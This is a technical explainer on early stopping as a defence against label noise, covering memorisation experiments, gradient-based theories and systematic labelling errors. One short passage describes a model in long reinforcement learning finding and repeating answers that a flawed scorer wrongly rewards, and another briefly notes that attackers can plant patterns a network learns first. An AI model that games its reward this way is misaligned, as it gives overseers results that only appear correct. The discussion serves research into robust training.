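# Early stopping as a defense against learning annotation errors

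## Early stopping and the errors it is meant to keep out

Early stopping means ending a machine learning model's training before the model has fitted its training data as closely as it could, or training to the end and then going back to an earlier saved copy (a checkpoint). It is an old remedy for overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training examples at the expense of new ones. It can also defend against annotation errors, which are labels, ratings or rewards that differ from the ones the designer intended. Someone sorting photographs may click "dog" for a cat, a rater may prefer the worse of two answers, and an automatic checker may accept a wrong solution. A model that trains on such data for long enough can learn to reproduce the mistakes. Early stopping helps if the model learns the correct structure in the data sooner than it learns the mistakes, because then some checkpoint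 contains most of the structure and few of the mistakes.

### Training, validation and patience

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, often millions of them. To train one on labelled images, a developer chooses a loss, which measures how far the network's predictions lie from the given labels, and lowers it by gradient descent. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

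θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

θ is the parameters, L is the average loss on the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An epoch is one full pass over the training data. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps, and a run may last many epochs. The update rule treats correct and wrong labels the same way. An image of a cat labeled "dog" moves the parameters toward predicting "dog", and its effect stays strong as long as the network still predicts "cat".

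The training error is the share of training examples on which the model's prediction differs from the given label, even when that label is wrong. Developers want a low error on examples the model has never seen. They can't compute that error exactly, so they estimate it on a validation set, a group of examples they hold out of training and use to compare checkpoints. Early in a run, the training and validation errors usually fall together. Later, the training error may keep falling while the validation error levels off or rises, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

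Early stopping ends the run around that turn. The most common rule, as Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) describe it in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, is to check the validation error after every epoch and stop once it has not fallen by more than some small amount for a set number of epochs, called the patience. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020), for instance, held out 6,000 training images and used a patience of five epochs as its baseline stopping rule.

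Suppose the validation error over nine epochs is 22, 17, 14, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15 and 16 percent. With a patience of five, training ends after epoch nine, because five epochs have passed without an improvement on epoch four. The developer then keeps the checkpoint from epoch four, so epoch four is the stopping point. Validation error fluctuates between epochs, and a rule with no patience would end many runs on a chance increase. Too much patience mostly wastes computing time, since the better checkpoint is still on disk.

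The benefit of early stopping against ordinary overfitting varies a good deal. Zhang and colleagues note in the textbook that it tends to bring little when the labels are right and the categories are separable, but becomes crucial when some labels are wrong. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found a moderate gain on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a network without the usual safeguards against overfitting, and it finished at 59.80 percent accuracy on test images after reaching 63.16 percent earlier in the run. They call this gain only a potential one because they used the test images to pick the best moment to stop. They saw no gain on the smaller CIFAR-10 collection.

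### Networks can fit any labels

The same paper is much better known for an experiment on CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, such as frog, truck and airplane. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with one drawn at random, so one frog might be labeled "truck" and the next "airplane". Because no rule connected pictures to labels, a network could lower its training error only by memorization, meaning that it fit each picture's label without learning anything that applied to other pictures. The researchers then trained several standard networks on these labels, using the same settings as for the true labels.

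| Network | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100.0% | 9.78% | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 99.82% | 9.86% | 100.0% | 76.07% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100.0% | 10.48% | 100.0% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 99.34% | 10.61% | 100.0% | 50.51% |

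With ten categories, guessing gives a test accuracy of 10 percent, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing that helped on the test set. Yet training accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished them from networks trained on the correct labels. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

The result held at a larger scale. On ImageNet, with over a million random labels, a bigger Inception network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy and 0.11 percent test accuracy without having its settings tuned for the task. Adding weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), two common ways to limit overfitting, lowered training accuracy only to 91.18 percent. The one exception on CIFAR-10 was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit the random labels.

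Real datasets rarely have all their labels wrong, and a variant of the experiment is closer to this case. The team replaced each label with a random one with probability *p*, and varied *p* from zero to one. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every value of *p*. As *p* rose, they took longer to converge, and their test error climbed steadily toward 90 percent, the error rate of random guessing. So the networks learned from the signal left in the labels, and also memorized the wrong labels.

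A theorem in the paper makes this less surprising. A two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can reproduce any labels on *n* examples, where *d* is the number of input values per example. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images in these experiments, *n* is 50,000 and *d* is 2,352 (28 by 28 pixels in three colors), which comes to about 102,000 parameters. The networks in the table had between 1.2 and 1.7 million. The theorem proves only that suitable parameters exist, but the experiment showed that ordinary gradient descent finds them.

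These networks therefore have enough capacity to fit annotation errors, and when trained to the end, they learn the wrong labels along with the right ones. Other defenses change the loss or clean the data, but early stopping changes only how long training lasts, so any protection it gives must come from the order in which the network learns. Final accuracies don't show that order, but experiments that track networks during training find that they tend to fit correct labels before random errors, and early stopping relies on this tendency.

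### Kinds of annotation error

How much the order of learning helps probably depends on the kind of annotation error. One convenient description of these errors is the probability P(*j* | *i*, *x*) that an annotator gives label *j* to an example *x* whose correct label is *i*.

When errors are random, the probability of each wrong label depends only on the correct label, not on anything else about the example *x*. In the simplest case, called symmetric noise, an annotator errs with probability ε and is equally likely to choose any of the *K* − 1 wrong categories, so each has probability ε/(*K* − 1). With ten categories and an error rate of 18 percent, each wrong category has a probability of 2 percent.

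The probability of a class-dependent error varies with *i* and *j*. For example, an annotator mislabels a cat as a dog more often than as a truck. The probability does not vary with *x*, so nothing about a particular cat predicts whether it will be mislabelled, and in that sense these errors are still random. The probability of a systematic error does vary with *x*. Systematic errors follow a pattern in the example itself (or in the output, where a model produces the outputs), and a model can learn that pattern.

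Human annotators make all of these errors. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image, and compared their answers with the official labels, which the team treated as clean (known to be correct). A single worker's label was wrong about 18 percent of the time. Taking the majority vote of the three workers lowered the error rate to 9.03 percent, while using a wrong label whenever any of the three had given one raised it to 40.21 percent.

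Outside a few easily confused groups, the mistakes were rare and spread over the remaining categories roughly as symmetric noise would be. A hurried worker who marks a frog as a ship makes this kind of random error. But workers swapped trucks and automobiles at a rate of roughly 25 to 30 percent, and they mistook animals for other animals more often than for vehicles. Researchers often imitate this class-dependent pattern with artificial errors. *Drainage* (2025) uses a typical recipe, relabeling a set fraction of trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses and cats as dogs.

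The best example of a systematic error comes from CIFAR-100, a companion collection with 100 categories that Wei and colleagues had relabelled in the same way. Some of its pictures show a man holding up a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but the workers tended to choose "man". That answer is arguably correct too, since the picture shows both, but it differs from the label the designers wanted, and for a visible reason. A network could learn to answer "man" whenever a person holds the fish, and it would then give that answer for new pictures too.

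To test whether such dependence on the image was common, the team sorted the images in each CIFAR-10 category into five clusters by appearance and compared workers' labelling errors across clusters. If the errors had depended only on the category, their pattern would have been the same in all five clusters, apart from chance. The patterns differed much more than those of artificial labels with the same category-level error rates, with a p-value on the order of 10⁻³⁶. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because the test pooled ten repetitions that reused the same human labels, and it does not measure how large the dependence is. Still, the conclusion that human errors depend partly on the image looks safe.

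The relabelled CIFAR-100 also shows that a class-dependent error can be more common than the correct label. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the label that workers gave most often was wrong. A network that learns the dominant pattern in such a class learns the error early in training, when early stopping relies on it to learn the correct labels.

### The condition for a useful stopping point

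Let A be the time by which the network has mostly learned the correct structure, and B the time by which it has mostly learned the errors. The interval between A and B is the learning-speed gap. A useful stopping point exists only when A comes well before B.

Early stopping needs A to come well before B because the network learns both the structure and the errors gradually, and will already have learned some errors by time A. Suppose A falls at epoch 20 and B at epoch 80. A checkpoint from epoch 25 would probably contain nearly all of the structure and only a few of the errors. If B fell at epoch 22, every checkpoint would either lack much of the structure or contain many of the errors. If B came before A, stopping early would keep the errors and lose some of the structure. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2019) likewise requires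 that, by the stopping point, the network has learned little from the wrong labels and enough from the right ones. It calls the stretch after the best stopping point the error-prone period, because the network memorizes wrong labels faster there and further training brings no benefit.

Developers also need a way to find a good stopping point. A developer who knew the correct label of every training example could identify it directly, but would not need early stopping. The patience rule needs only a validation set, which often comes from the same annotators as the training data and contains the same kinds of error. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the example of an annotator who adds a small positive amount to the target values in both sets. A model that learns to predict too high will then score better on the validation set, so training will continue under the rule.

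Early stopping depends on the network learning the intended structure before it learns the annotation errors, and several circumstances could break this condition. Systematic errors have structure too, and a network might learn it as quickly as the intended structure, or more quickly. Large language models are commonly pretrained in a single pass, seeing each example about once. The networks of Zhang and colleagues began to fit random labels only after several passes through the data, so it is unclear whether a model trained in a single pass ever starts to fit the errors, or what stopping early would then prevent. Larger models have more capacity and may fit everything sooner, including errors, which could shift the two learning times by different amounts.

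The remaining case is long reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score used in training, called the proxy reward, may differ from the true reward, which the designer intended. Unlike errors in a fixed dataset, the scorer's mistakes appear only when the model produces answers that trigger them. A long run gives the model many chances to find an answer that the scorer wrongly rates highly, and then to repeat it.

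## Why networks learn correct labels before random errors

### The order in early experiments

Two sets of experiments, from 2017 and 2020, established that networks tend to fit correct labels first, and researchers later developed theories to explain the results. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and recorded accuracy throughout training. On both datasets, validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fit the random labels. Random labels carry no information about new images, so the peak must have come from learning the correct ones.

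The team also trained a network on the digits 100 times, for one epoch each, from different random starting points. The network classified many real images correctly in almost every run and misclassified others just as consistently. When the researchers replaced the images with random pixels, the remaining differences between examples looked like chance. A real image that the network nearly always gets right after one epoch probably fits a pattern it shares with other images. The team also counted the validation images whose predicted category changed after an unnoticeably small change to the pixels. A high count means the boundaries between categories are intricate. The count rose sharply as the networks moved from fitting real data to fitting random labels.

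In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) tracked a network's predictions for mislabelled training images, which validation accuracy doesn't show. They flipped 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and trained a ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers. Early in training, the network predicted the true category for many of the mislabelled images, such as "cat" for a cat labelled "truck". Later it predicted the wrong label, "truck", for the same image.

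They plotted the shares as curves. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) gives numbers for a similar experiment with multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks without convolutions. The table shows these networks after five epochs.

| Share of training labels that are wrong | Mislabelled examples predicted correctly | Training accuracy, counted against the given labels |
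|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 79.0% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 59.1% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 39.3% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 20.0% |

At that point the networks had memorized at most 3 percent of the wrong labels. Their training accuracy was close to the share of correct labels because they matched almost only the correct ones. Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete around epochs 18 to 23. After 200 epochs the networks had memorized 96 to 98 percent of the wrong labels. Stopping between epochs 5 and 10 would have prevented nearly all of this memorization, although a developer could not have identified that interval from training accuracy alone.

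The 2017 paper offered no detailed mechanism for this order. The 2020 paper proved that it occurs in a linear model, and a theory published in 2025 derives the same two stages for a network with a hidden layer. Both explanations depend on how the gradients of different training examples combine.

### Opposing gradients

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, worked out the mechanism by looking at the gradient of each example separately. Take a task with two categories, cat and dog. Let *y* be the given label, 1 for cat and 0 for dog, and let *f*(*x*) be the probability of "cat" that the network predicts for image *x*. The network computes this probability from a raw score *h*(*x*). One example then moves the parameters in proportion to

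(*y* − *f*(*x*)) ∇*h*(*x*)

The vector ∇*h*(*x*) is the direction in parameter space that raises the score of *x* fastest. It depends on the image and the network, but not on the label. The label affects the training step only through *y* − *f*(*x*), which determines whether the step goes forward or backward along that direction, and how far.

Similar images have similar vectors ∇*h*. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin proved this for very wide two-layer networks and measured the same relation in three- and five-layer networks. Images of cats therefore tend to move the parameters in roughly the same direction. Changing a cat's label to "dog" reverses the sign of its step. Before training, *f*(*x*) is about 0.5, so the factor is +0.5 for a cat labelled "cat" and −0.5 for a cat labelled "dog". The two steps have about the same length and point in nearly opposite directions. In an experiment on the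 digits 0 and 1 with 30 percent wrong labels, the combined gradient of a digit's mislabelled images was at an angle of nearly 180 degrees to that of its correctly labelled images.

Suppose the training set contains 1,000 images of cats, 800 labelled "cat" and 200 labelled "dog", and each image initially pulls the parameters toward its label with a strength of one unit. The correct labels pull toward "cat" with 800 units and the wrong ones pull the opposite way with 200, which leaves a net pull of 600 units toward "cat". With no errors, it would be 1,000. The parameters therefore move in the same direction as they would with perfect labels, but 0.6 times as far. In general, errors at the start of training multiply the step length by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate, so 40 percent wrong labels would shorten the steps to 0.2 of their length. Each step toward "cat" also makes the network worse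 at predicting the wrong labels.

This advantage shrinks as the network learns. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network predicts the same probability of "cat" for all 1,000 images. As that probability rises, the gap between prediction and label shrinks for each correctly labeled image and grows for each mislabeled one.

| Predicted probability of "cat" | Pull of the 800 correct labels | Pull of the 200 wrong labels | Net pull toward "cat" |
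|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| 0.6 | 640 | 240 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 480 | 280 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 320 | 320 | 0 |

The pulls from the correct and incorrect labels balance when the network predicts "cat" with probability 0.8, the share of correct labels. The cat images as a group then no longer change the network, but each image's prediction still differs from its label. The network can close those gaps only by using whatever distinguishes the 200 mislabelled cats from the other 800, such as a particular patch of background. If the errors are random, those details don't help it classify other cats, and learning them is memorization.

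Real networks follow this pattern fairly closely. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin trained a network to tell the digits 7 and 9 apart with 40 percent of the labels wrong. At the start, the combined gradient of the correctly labelled examples was about 1.5 times as large as that of the mislabelled ones, as expected from their 60 to 40 ratio. The gradient ratio fell steadily to about 1 at or before the best stopping point. The network's error on the mislabelled digits, measured against their given labels, rose from 50 percent toward 100 percent and turned back toward zero only after the stopping point. Tests with all ten MNIST digits and with CIFAR-10 showed similar results for most of the early stage.

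Having more categories helps the correct labels because random errors are spread across more wrong labels. With *K* categories and symmetric noise, the correct examples' advantage for their own category at the start of training is about (*K* − 1)(1 − ε)/ε. For ten categories, this advantage is 13.5 at an error rate of 40 percent and 2.25 at 80 percent, and it falls to 1 only at 90 percent. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin assume that fewer than half of the labels are wrong, so the last two figures apply their formula outside that assumption. Those figures still suggest why a network can predict most true labels when four in five of the given ones are wrong. If all the errors in a category went to one other category, the correct labels would keep their advantage only while they outnumbered that single wrong label.

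### Fast and slow directions

Opposing gradients explain which way the network moves at first. To see how much longer the errors take, it helps to split the labels into parts that the network learns at different speeds. The usual analysis assumes a squared loss, steps so small that training becomes a continuous process (called gradient flow), and vectors ∇*h* that barely change during training. Let *r* be the list of differences between the given labels and the network's outputs, with one entry per training example. Then

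d*r*/d*t* = −*K r*, where *K*ᵢⱼ = ∇*h*(*x*ᵢ) · ∇*h*(*x*ⱼ)

In this equation *K* is a matrix, and its entry *K*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly a step on example *j* changes the output for example *i*. Every such matrix has eigenvectors, which here are patterns of error across the training set that shrink without changing shape. Each shrinks at a rate λ, its eigenvalue. By time *t*, the network has learned the fraction

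1 − exp(−λ*t*)

of that pattern. It takes about 3/λ to learn 95 percent, so a pattern with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times longer.

Shared patterns have large eigenvalues because many examples push the outputs the same way. In the example of the 1,000 cats, assume the vectors ∇*h* all have the same length and any two have an overlap *c*, the cosine of the angle between them. The pattern in which all 1,000 outputs rise together then has an eigenvalue proportional to 1 + 999*c*, and any pattern whose rises and falls add up to zero across the cats has one proportional to 1 − *c*. With an overlap of only 0.09, the first eigenvalue is about 100 times the second, and the ratio grows with the number of images.

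Suppose, using invented rates for illustration, that λ is 1 for structure that the cats share and 0.01 for details of individual images. "Cat" is coded as +1 and "dog" as −1, so a positive output means "cat". If 800 cat images are labeled correctly and 200 are labeled "dog", the average label is 0.6, which is the shared part. The part specific to individual images is each label's deviation from that average, which is +0.4 for correct labels and −1.6 for wrong ones.

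| Time | Shared structure learned | Example-specific errors learned | Output for correctly labelled cats | Output for mislabelled cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 47 | 100% | 37.5% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 300 | 100% | 95.0% | 0.98 | −0.92 |

At *t* = 5 the network calls every cat a cat, including the 200 with the wrong label. It takes until *t* = 300 to learn 95 percent of the errors, but its outputs for the mislabelled cats cross zero at about *t* = 47, when it has learned little more than a third of the example-specific part. The safe interval for stopping is therefore much shorter than the gap between the two learning times. It also depends entirely on λ being small for the errors. If their rate were 0.5, as it might be for systematic errors, the network would have learned about 92 percent of them by *t* = 5.

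Measurements on a real network support the idea that only a few directions are fast. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) took a network with about 270,000 parameters and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, and computed the singular values of the network's Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the vectors ∇*h*. Only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest. The eigenvalues λ are the squares of these singular values, so all but 10 to 20 of up to 10,000 patterns would be learned at no more than a hundredth of the fastest rate. The singular values had much the same distribution before and after training, which is some support for treating the rates as fixed, although the directions may still have changed.

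### What the theorems assume

Li and colleagues used the spectral picture to prove a theorem about training data that form tight clusters. They assume that the clusters are of similar size and that all inputs in a cluster have the same true label. Each category's label is a number between −1 and 1, and the share of wrong labels in every cluster is at most one eighth of the smallest distance between any two categories' labels. The network has one hidden layer, which must be wide compared with the number of clusters, but the required width doesn't depend on the number of examples. Gradient descent with a squared loss trains only the weights into that layer, starting from random values.

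Under these conditions, with high probability, there is an early step at which the network assigns the true label to every input close to a cluster's center, including every mislabelled training example. The number of steps needed is at most on the order of the number of clusters, and the weights stay fairly close to their starting values throughout.

Errors are slow to learn because the clusters are tight. A mislabelled example is very close to correctly labelled ones, so a network that fits both must turn a tiny difference between inputs into a large difference between outputs. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and their labels differ by 2, the output has to change 200 times as much as the input. Li and colleagues prove that the weights must then move a distance that grows in proportion to that ratio. The true labels lie along the Jacobian's singular directions with large singular values, and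 the errors along those with small ones.

The theorem covers fewer errors than real networks can tolerate. With two categories labelled −1 and 1, up to 25 percent of the labels in a cluster may be wrong. With ten categories spaced evenly over the same range, the limit is 1 in 36, or less than 3 percent. Yet when Li and colleagues corrupted half of the MNIST training labels, an early-stopped network still agreed with the true labels on nearly all of the training images. The assumption about clusters is also demanding. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin object that it requires several correctly labelled examples at practically the same spot as each mislabelled one, which real datasets often lack.

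Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved a theorem for a model without a hidden layer and data without tight clusters. Their data come from two round clouds of points in *p* dimensions, centered at +*v* and −*v*, where *v* is a vector of length 1. Each cloud's radius is far larger than the distance between the centers. Some of the labels are random. Gradient descent trains a linear classifier on *n* such points, where *p* is somewhat smaller than *n* and both grow without limit.

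They prove that early in training, the classifier's accuracy on the mislabelled points, measured against the true labels, rises from about 50 percent to more than 99.99 percent, provided that the scatter in each dimension is small enough. During this period, the correctly labelled examples contribute less and less to the gradient, while the mislabelled ones contribute more. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorizes every wrong label.

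The linear classifier learns wrong labels slowly because the points have only the direction *v* in common. With so many dimensions, each point's random scatter is nearly perpendicular to that of most others, so the points' contributions to the gradient add up along *v* but mostly not along the scatter. The many dimensions also leave enough spare directions for the classifier to fit each wrong label eventually. Since a linear classifier has no layers in which to build features, this order of learning can't be unique to deep networks.

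Neither theorem covers a network whose features change during training. A linear classifier has no features to change, and the hidden layer in the theorem of Li and colleagues stays close to its random start. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a small convolutional network whose features do change. Each artificial example consists of two patches. One contains a signal that is the same for every example in a category and has the opposite sign in the other category. The other patch contains random noise unique to the example. Each label is flipped with a fixed probability below one half. The analysis splits every filter (a set of weights that responds to a patch) into the amount of signal and the amount of each example's noise that it has picked up.

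In the first stage, every filter picks up more of the signal than of any single example's noise. The network then assigns every training example to its true category, including the mislabelled ones. In the second stage, the training loss approaches zero, which can't happen while the network contradicts the wrong labels. For a fixed share of the mislabelled examples, the noise therefore comes to outweigh the signal, and the network fits their wrong labels. According to the theorem, the test error is at most very small at the end of the first stage, but by the end of the second it is at least half the smaller of the two categories' flip rates. If 20 percent of the labels in each category were wrong, it would be at least 10 percent.

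The network learns errors more slowly in this case because the signal repeats across examples and the noise doesn't. One of the paper's experiments used 100 examples, a signal of length 20, noise in 2,000 dimensions and a flip rate of 10 percent. For a filter that responds to one category, about 45 correctly labelled examples strengthen the response to the signal and 5 mislabelled ones weaken it, for a net pull of 40 examples. The update rule multiplies each example's contribution by the squared length of the patch, which is 400 for the signal and about 2,000 for the noise. At the start, the signal therefore grows at a rate of about 40 × 400 = 16,000 and the noise of one example at about 2,000, a ratio of eight to one. A weaker signal or fewer examples could remove this lead, so the theorem includes a condition on the strength of the signal.

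Han and colleagues then trained a VGG network, a standard deep convolutional design, on the airplane and automobile images in CIFAR-10 with 20 percent of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the mislabelled images, measured against their wrong labels, fell at first and then rose to 100 percent. A tool that scores how much each pixel contributes to a prediction showed that the network relied on wings and outlines at epochs 1 and 41, and on background clutter at epochs 81 and 121.

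However, the guarantee that damage occurs late in training depends on an unusual choice of test data. Each test example combines the correct signal with a noise patch from a training example, and the team adds fresh random noise of equal strength to the patch. The reused patches imitate misleading backgrounds that recur in practice. A network that has memorized a wrong label for such a patch will often repeat the error when the patch reappears. On test images with new backgrounds, this memorization might do less harm. Han and colleagues also limit their claims to random label errors and two-layer networks.

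### Holding the early state without stopping

If the errors take over because the correct examples' pull fades, then keeping that pull strong should delay memorization, and training could continue. Liu, Razavian and colleagues built a method on this idea, called early-learning regularization. It adds a term to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which penalizes a low predicted probability for the given label:

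loss = cross-entropy + (*a*/*n*) Σ log(1 − *p*ᵢ · *t*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the network's predicted probabilities for image *i*, *t*ᵢ is a running average of its past predictions for that image, and *a* sets the strength of the term. The product *p*ᵢ · *t*ᵢ is close to 1 when the network confidently repeats its past predictions. The logarithm is then strongly negative, which lowers the loss.

If an image of a cat is labelled "dog" but the network called it a cat early in training, cross-entropy pulls the prediction toward "dog" and the added term pulls it back toward "cat", so the wrong label has little effect. For a correctly labelled cat, cross-entropy stops pulling once the network has fitted the label, but the added term continues to pull toward "cat". Correctly labelled examples therefore continue to contribute most of the gradient.

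On CIFAR-10 with 40 percent symmetric noise, the method raised a ResNet-34's test accuracy from 81.88 to 89.15 percent. With 80 percent noise the gain was larger, from 53.82 to 73.86 percent. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, a collection of a million photographs from shopping websites, where accuracy rose from 69.10 to 72.87 percent. An estimated 38.5 percent of Clothing1M's labels are wrong, and because the labels come from the text around each photograph, the errors are unlikely to be purely random. The method's added term preserves the network's early predictions, including any label errors the network has already learned.

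Other techniques also slow memorization. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout made random labels harder to fit, with little loss of validation accuracy on real ones. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes each gradient at slightly altered parameters, chosen to raise the loss. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) report in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* that SAM's best test accuracy was 17 percent higher than that of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 30 percent wrong labels. Accuracy peaked in the middle of training with both SAM and ordinary training, so SAM improved the early state but didn't remove the need to stop early.

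Baek and colleagues also used SAM to test the fading-gradient explanation. They proved that in a linear model, SAM gives extra weight to low-loss examples, which early in training are mostly the correctly labeled ones. These examples then dominated the gradient for longer, and peak accuracy rose. SAM also reweighted examples this way in deep networks, but applying the reweighting alone barely improved accuracy. Nearly all of the gain came from SAM's effect on the network's Jacobian. This effect seems to limit the size of the network's outputs, which may keep the loss on correctly labeled examples from vanishing and so indirectly preserve some of their contribution to the gradient. The balance between correctly and incorrectly labeled examples therefore appears to be only part of the explanation for deep networks.

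### Exceptions

The fact that networks learn errors late justifies early stopping only if learning those errors does harm. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) hypothesizes that large, deep image classifiers that perform competitively gain nothing from early stopping, even when a large share of the labels is unpredictable. It bases this on experiments that tracked the error on new pictures of cats and dogs during training, along with the share of automobile pictures in the training set whose unpredictable labels the network had not yet fit. The theory of Han and colleagues implies that early stopping does help the shallow network they studied.

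The two results may be compatible because the errors are in different places. A network could perhaps memorize arbitrary labels for automobiles without changing how it treats cats and dogs, whereas a mislabelled cat gives it false information about cats themselves. The lower accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-34 in the experiments with early-learning regularization suggests that errors of the second kind do harm, even in a fairly deep network.

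Sometimes the order reverses. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers fitted the wrong answers before the right ones. This happened in both small and large networks, and the difference in speed was greater when errors were rarer. The paper attributes the reversal to full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole training set, and argues that training can then push the network more strongly toward a wrong label than toward a correct one.

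Full-batch training can't be the whole cause, since the theorems of Li and colleagues, of Liu, Razavian and colleagues, and of Han and colleagues all apply to it and still show that networks learn correct labels first. The task probably matters too. Two images of cats look alike and have the same label, but two sums that differ in one digit usually have different answers, so correct examples of arithmetic may not reinforce one another early in training. The task can't be the whole cause either, because a similar reversal occurred in the paper's MNIST experiment with a three-layer network and full-batch training, even though images of the same digit resemble each other.

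## How systematic errors narrow, close or reverse the gap

Systematic errors, unlike random ones, follow a pattern that many examples share, so a network can learn them together, much as it learns the correct structure. In human labels for photographs, researchers have measured a smaller gap between how quickly networks learn correct and incorrect labels, though the gap mostly remains. Attackers can reverse the gap by planting patterns that a network learns well before anything else.

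### Errors that pull together

In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 images of cats are labelled "dog". In the part of the gradient that all cats share, the 800 correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. The rest of the gradient is specific to each image, and if the errors are random, these parts point in unrelated directions. If each is one unit long, the sum for all 200 mislabelled images is only about √200, or 14 units long.

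Now suppose the annotators mislabelled as dogs exactly the cats that wore a lead. All 200 images show the same object, so the specific parts of their gradients line up, and their sum can be as long as 200 units. The other 800 cats wear no lead, so their gradients hardly oppose this sum. Dogs on leads add to it, because their correct label is also "dog". The network can therefore learn the rule "an animal on a lead is a dog", and it will apply it to new pictures.

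### Frequency and strength

A linear model shows how fast such a rule is learned. Its output is a weighted sum of input features, *f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ, and gradient flow on a squared loss changes each weight at the rate

d*w*ₖ/d*t* = average over all examples of *x*ₖ(*y* − *f*(*x*))

Suppose feature *k* has the value *s* in a share *p* of the examples and zero in the rest, and has no correlation with the other features. Let *c* = *s w*ₖ be the amount it adds to the output where it is present, and *c*\* the amount that would fit the labels best. Only the share *p* contributes to the average, and each of those examples contributes *s*(*c*\* − *c*). Multiplying by *s* to get from the weight to the output gives

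d*c*/d*t* = *p s*² (*c*\* − *c*)

The feature's learning rate, λ in the spectral formula, is its frequency times its squared strength. Strength is squared because a stronger feature has a larger gradient and each change in its weight moves the output further. The formula does not depend on whether the labels are right.

Two invented datasets show how this affects the stopping point. In both, half the images show cats (+1) and half show dogs (−1). The correct structure is a feature of unit strength in every image, so its λ is 1. In the first dataset, 20 percent of the images show an animal on a lead, equally often a cat or a dog, and the annotators label all of these animals as dogs. The lead has unit strength, so its λ is 0.2. In the second, 5 percent of the images carry a large watermark from a dog-food company, again equally often on cats and dogs, and an import script has labelled them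 all "dog". The watermark has a squared strength of 40, so its λ is 2.

| Time | Correct structure learned | Lead pattern learned | Output for a cat on a lead | Watermark pattern learned | Output for a watermarked cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 18% | 0.32 | 86% | −0.26 |
| 5 | 99% | 63% | 0.16 | 100% | −0.06 |
| 8 | 100% | 80% | 0.00 | 100% | −0.05 |
| 15 | 100% | 95% | −0.15 | 100% | −0.05 |

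The model classifies cats on leads correctly until about *t* = 8. It has learned 95 percent of the correct structure by *t* = 3, so a developer can usefully stop training between those two points. This interval is much shorter than in the previous example, where random errors made predictions wrong only at about *t* = 47. There is no such interval for watermarked cats. Their output is negative from the first step, so every checkpoint classifies them as dogs, and stopping before *t* = 3 only loses correct structure.

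*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* found that when label errors are random, a network's agreement with the wrong labels falls before it rises. This early fall would not happen with the watermarked cats.

The formula is only a guide to real networks, whose features overlap and change during training. Strength depends on the network as well as the data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, showed this with a modified CIFAR-10. They colored one pixel of each image pink and made its position the correct label. They introduced systematic errors by labeling some images with the object in the picture instead. A plain multilayer perceptron can learn the pixel's position from far fewer examples than a convolutional network, which is built to recognize objects.

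Replacing correct labels with object labels did far more harm to the convolutional network, which is better suited to learning object labels, than to the perceptron. With half the labels replaced, the perceptron finished at 90.46 percent test accuracy and the convolutional network at 68.07 percent. With three quarters replaced, they finished at 60.16 and 26.97 percent. The difference arises partly because the convolutional network is worse at the pixel task. When 80 percent of the labels were random, the convolutional network scored 10.15 percent and the perceptron 97.57 percent. Both networks also trained until they fitted nearly every label, so the experiment measured the final damage and not the order of learning.

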